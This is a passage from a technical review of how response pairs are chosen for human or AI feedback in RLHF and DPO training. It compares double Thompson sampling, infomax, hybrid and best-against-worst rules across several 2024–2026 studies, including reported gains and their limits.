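The flattening makes the extrapolation even less certain. As passive exploration nears its plateau, each small gain in win rate takes many more passive queries, and no number of them can reach a win rate above the plateau. The ratio of query counts therefore rises sharply, even if double TS is improving slowly. If the plateau comes from the buffer or the frozen embedding, the growing ratio reflects those limits and is a poor predictor for a system that could keep learning from billions of labels.

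In their 2026 follow-up, Asghari and colleagues used a system that also updates the language model and selects pairs with a rule like infomax. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary training on 200,000, a measured gain of just over tenfold. They project a 1,000-fold gain at one million labels by fitting each system's win rate after n labels to the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

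where a and b are constants fitted separately for each system. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at one million, the efficient system's b must be a little more than twice the baseline's. The baseline's curve must also hold up to one billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used.

The 2024 argument that faster learning could save decades assumes that rating ideas is easier than composing them. A model might generate millions of ideas, one of them ingenious, and enough human feedback could teach it to recognize that one. Faster learning would save decades only if collecting the feedback would otherwise take that long and a shortage of feedback were the main obstacle. The 2024 experiments tested neither condition.

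## What later experiments found

In the 2024 experiments, the raters' choices trained only the reward model, and Gemini Nano never changed. Later studies used such choices to train the language model as well. In the two that tested double Thompson sampling, other rules for choosing response pairs produced better final models than it did, and in one of those studies, choosing pairs at random usually did too.

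### Serving users and paying annotators

In their 2024 paper on the contextual dueling bandit, Liu and colleagues distinguish two problems. A chat service that learns from its users faces an explore-and-exploit problem, while a developer who pays annotators faces a best-arm identification problem. Only the chat service needs to show good responses while it learns. Double TS shows two responses that each look best under some plausible reward function, so Liu and colleagues consider it a rule for the chat service. They object that Dwaracherla and colleagues tested it on the developer's problem.

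The objection applies better to the original algorithm than to the 2024 version, which has a redrawing step like the one Russo used for best-arm identification. Liu and colleagues cite Russo on the weakness of ordinary Thompson sampling, but the version of double TS they test includes this redrawing step. Their experiment is better evidence than this argument.

For paid annotators, they propose a hybrid rule that keeps the first draw and replaces the second:

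1. Draw a head at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. For every other candidate, calculate each head's probability that the first response would beat it.
3. Choose the candidate for which these probabilities vary most.

In the earlier example with three heads and four responses, heads 2 and 3 give A as the first response. A's most uncertain opponent is B, with a variance of 0.071, compared with 0.043 for D and zero for C. Head 1 gives B as the first response, and B's most uncertain opponent is D. The hybrid therefore makes the same query as double TS two thirds of the time and as infomax one third of the time.

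Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) tested a similar mixture in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. Their rule scores each possible opponent partly on its strength and partly on how uncertain the outcome is. On a two-dimensional test function, weighting the two equally found the optimum with the fewest queries. This supports mixing the two aims, though a two-dimensional function is far simpler than a language model's responses.

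Liu and colleagues compared their hybrid with double TS and a pure-uncertainty rule on summarizing Reddit posts. Pythia, an open language model with one billion parameters, generated 20 candidate summaries of each post, and an ensemble of 20 heads guided the choice of pair. A reward model with eight billion parameters labeled the pairs. The researchers then trained Pythia on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

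The pure-uncertainty rule chose the pair whose score gap varied most across the heads. Infomax differs slightly in using the variance of the win probability. If one head predicts a gap of 5 and another a gap of 10, both imply a near-certain win, so the variance is large under the pure-uncertainty rule but almost zero under infomax.

Double TS showed the rater the best summaries during training, and the pure-uncertainty rule showed the worst. When the researchers tested the trained model on other posts, however, the hybrid had learned fastest, followed by the pure-uncertainty rule and then double TS. In 2024, by contrast, infomax had fallen far behind double TS.

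Liu and colleagues explain that two similarly good responses provide less information and produce smaller DPO updates. DPO pushes the model toward one text and away from the other, and these pushes largely cancel if the texts are alike. This may partly explain the conflict with the 2024 result, since the 2024 experiments did not train the language model on their pairs. However, a reward model's updates also shrink when it represents two responses similarly, and double TS still came first in 2024.

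Label noise is unlikely to be the reason either. The simulated rater always preferred the summary with the higher score, so even a close comparison gave a reliable label. Noise like that in the 2024 experiments would make close comparisons less informative and would probably hurt double TS more. However, the comparison of rules covered only one task and the smallest of the three models in the study, with three runs per rule.

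### How much selection saves when the language model learns too

SEA, the full system built by Liu and colleagues, reached the same win rates as passive online training with between a fifth and a half of the queries. Some of this gain came from synthetic labels. After the first 1,000 samples, the ensemble's own heads labeled about 30 percent of the language model's training comparisons without using any queries. Choosing pairs actively beat passive selection even without synthetic labels, and adding them improved the results further.

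The same study included a version modeled on the 2024 system, which used best-of-N and never updated the language model. It stopped improving once its reward model had converged. Versions that also trained the language model did better. These results support the suspicion that the fixed language model limited the 2024 win rates.

Active selection does not always help. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier method that chooses pairs by the language model's own preference margins. It saved many queries with the one-billion-parameter model but performed almost the same as passive selection with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. SEA kept its advantage at all three model sizes, and also when GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the rater.

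*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO with newer models of up to seven billion parameters. It suggests that random pairs are informative enough because these models start with strong abilities and produce varied candidates. It tested only one active method, which picks prompts by entropy (how unpredictable the model's output is) and then filters pairs by reward margin. The result is therefore a reason for caution about active selection in general, but it provides little evidence about ensembles or double TS.

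### Building a dataset for other models

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used selection rules to build preference datasets that could train other models. Thirty open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 heads estimated the responses' rewards, and each rule selected one pair of responses per prompt. A large language model, Qwen 3 235B, scored both responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average became the preferred one.

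The researchers then trained two new models on each finished dataset, both starting from the same eight-billion-parameter model. One was a language model trained with DPO, which they tested on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. The other was a reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures how well reward models recognize better answers.

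Besides double TS and a version of infomax, they tested a new rule called double reverse Thompson sampling. It draws plausible rewards and takes the highest-scoring response, then draws again and takes the lowest. This best-against-worst rule gave much better results than double TS:

| Selection rule | Average gain on four language-model tests | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Judge's average score: preferred / rejected |
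|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 / 3.56 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 / 3.16 |
| Double TS | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 / 4.58 |
| Best against worst | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 / 1.97 |

The gains are relative to the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the four language-model tests and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. Double TS found excellent responses, as its designers intended, but the average gap between its preferred and rejected responses was only 0.27 points, compared with 2.78 for the best-against-worst rule. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that two strong answers give a weak training signal, because the model learns more from a clear contrast.

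The weak result for double TS is fairly consistent. Double TS also did worse than random pairs on both measures with three other prompt collections, although the RewardBench 2 scores were almost equal on one of them. Gains on the helpfulness test are much larger than on the other three tests and dominate the average, but double TS, random pairs and best against worst rank in the same order without it.

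The best-against-worst rule's advantage in reward modeling is less certain. When the researchers repeated its selection process with five random seeds, the average gain on the language-model tests was 0.114, still well above the result for random pairs. On RewardBench 2 it was 0.277, about the same as for random pairs.

Response pairs with a clear contrast can be useful even without labels. One baseline paired responses from Qwen models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and assumed that the larger model's response was better. It gained 0.137 on the language-model tests, more than any active rule, but only 0.100 on RewardBench 2. A dataset can therefore be good for DPO even if a reward model learns little from it about people's or a judge's preferences.

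### Why the result may not carry over to 2024

The 2024 double Thompson sampling rule uses one head to rank every response. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze and colleagues instead calculate the mean and standard deviation of each response's reward across the heads, then draw a separate random value for each response from the range around its mean.

Separate draws can reverse a ranking on which all the heads agree. In the earlier example, where both reward functions put response A one point ahead of response B, this version of double TS would rank B first one time in eight. Melikidze and colleagues did not test how much this matters.

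The pool of candidates probably matters more. In 2024, one small model wrote all 100 candidates, whereas this pool included some of the strongest open models and some very weak ones. When the researchers restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, the best-against-worst rule's gain on the language-model tests fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090. The gain evidently depends on a wide range of quality, which responses from a single model may not provide.

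The judge may also have made double TS look worse. Many responses from strong models received nearly perfect scores, so the labels on double TS's pairs often depended on small differences. In a separate check, the judge agreed with human annotators 62.7 percent of the time. Its choices between two excellent answers may be weak evidence of which one people would prefer.

The ranking also depended on how the researchers trained the language model. With IPO, an alternative to DPO, double TS gained 0.128 and random pairs 0.123, a difference well within the variation between runs. With SimPO, another alternative, double TS gained 0.103, far more than with DPO but less than the 0.166 for random pairs. The best-against-worst rule gained 0.158 with IPO and 0.181 with SimPO. It stayed ahead of double TS, but its lead over random pairs was much smaller than with DPO.

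Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are especially informative when the goal is to predict which response in each pair people prefer, so a clear contrast is not necessarily the best pair to show a rater. A label adds little when the winner is already predictable and only the size of its lead is uncertain. A label is more useful when the winner is still in doubt, even if the range of plausible score gaps is narrower. Their methods improved reward-model accuracy and best-of-N results over existing baselines.

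The two findings are compatible because the goals differ. Zhao and Jun choose labels that help a reward model rank responses, which was also the task in 2024. DPO trains the language model directly on each labeled pair, teaching it what to write and what to avoid, so a pair can be useful even when the winner is obvious.

### Updating the language model after every batch

The 2026 follow-up by Asghari and colleagues, which shares three of the 2024 paper's four authors, doesn't use double TS. Its system trains a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and updates both the language model and the reward model after every batch of 64 choices. For each prompt, Gemma generates 16 responses, and the system uses its 100 heads to choose a pair by infomax.

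In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. Under this rule, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", so the rater would be choosing between different answers.

The system's gain of just over tenfold, reported earlier, is relative to offline training, which collects all the choices from the original language model, then fits the reward model, and then trains the language model. The comparison therefore combines the effects of several changes.

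Asghari and colleagues partly separated the effect of updating the language model during collection from the effect of using uncertainty by testing two intermediate systems. One repeated the offline process every 400 batches, using the improved language model to write the next responses. The other updated both models after every batch but chose pairs at random. Both did much better than offline training, so a good part of the gain comes from updating the language model while collecting choices. Adding the 100 heads and the infomax rule brought a further large improvement. The paper gives the tenfold figure only for the complete system against offline training and doesn't give an equivalent figure for uncertainty alone.

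This also makes the figure hard to compare with the two- to fivefold gain that Liu and colleagues found. Their passive baseline already updated the language model online, so it was harder to beat.

Online training also needed a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to work well. Asghari and colleagues add it to the training signal for each response in a pair. Without the nudge, the signal is the reward model's predicted probability that the response wins, minus one half. A response with a 0.7 chance of winning gets a signal of 0.2, which makes the language model more likely to write it, and its opponent gets −0.2. With a nudge of 0.01, for example, the signals become 0.21 and −0.19.

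Without the nudge, performance collapsed after a number of batches. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model avoided the collapse, but the final win rate was lower than with the nudge. The nudge isn't used to choose which pairs raters see, and both online systems in the main comparison used it. It therefore helps explain why both beat offline training, but not why the infomax system beat the one using random pairs.

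The success of an infomax-like rule is surprising after its poor results in 2024 and in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. One possible reason is that the 2026 system can train the language model on pairs the rater hasn't labeled. It asks the rater about an uncertain pair, then also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, with the reward model supplying the preference. It trains the same way on another 64 prompts without requesting labels. The language model thus gets the strong contrasts that Melikidze and colleagues found useful, while the rater's time goes to reducing uncertainty.

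The improving language model may also help infomax. In 2024, infomax could keep selecting poor responses for feedback because Gemini Nano kept generating them. As Gemma improves, more of the uncertain pairs should consist of good responses. Asghari and colleagues tested neither explanation. They also report no run with double TS, so their results do not show whether it or infomax would work better in the new system.

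The projected 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Salt, describes the measured gain as solid but is more cautious about the projection, partly because the whole study relies on one simulator.

Liu, Melikidze, Asghari and their colleagues all used AI models in place of human raters. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) comes somewhat closer to human feedback, with an experiment that selected training pairs from 160,800 comparisons crowdworkers had already labeled in Anthropic's dataset. Language models trained on pairs chosen by the paper's method did better than those trained on pairs chosen by a benchmark rule, at every amount of data tested. However, GPT-4.1 judged the results, and selecting from old comparisons doesn't provide human feedback on the new responses a model writes as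 it learns.
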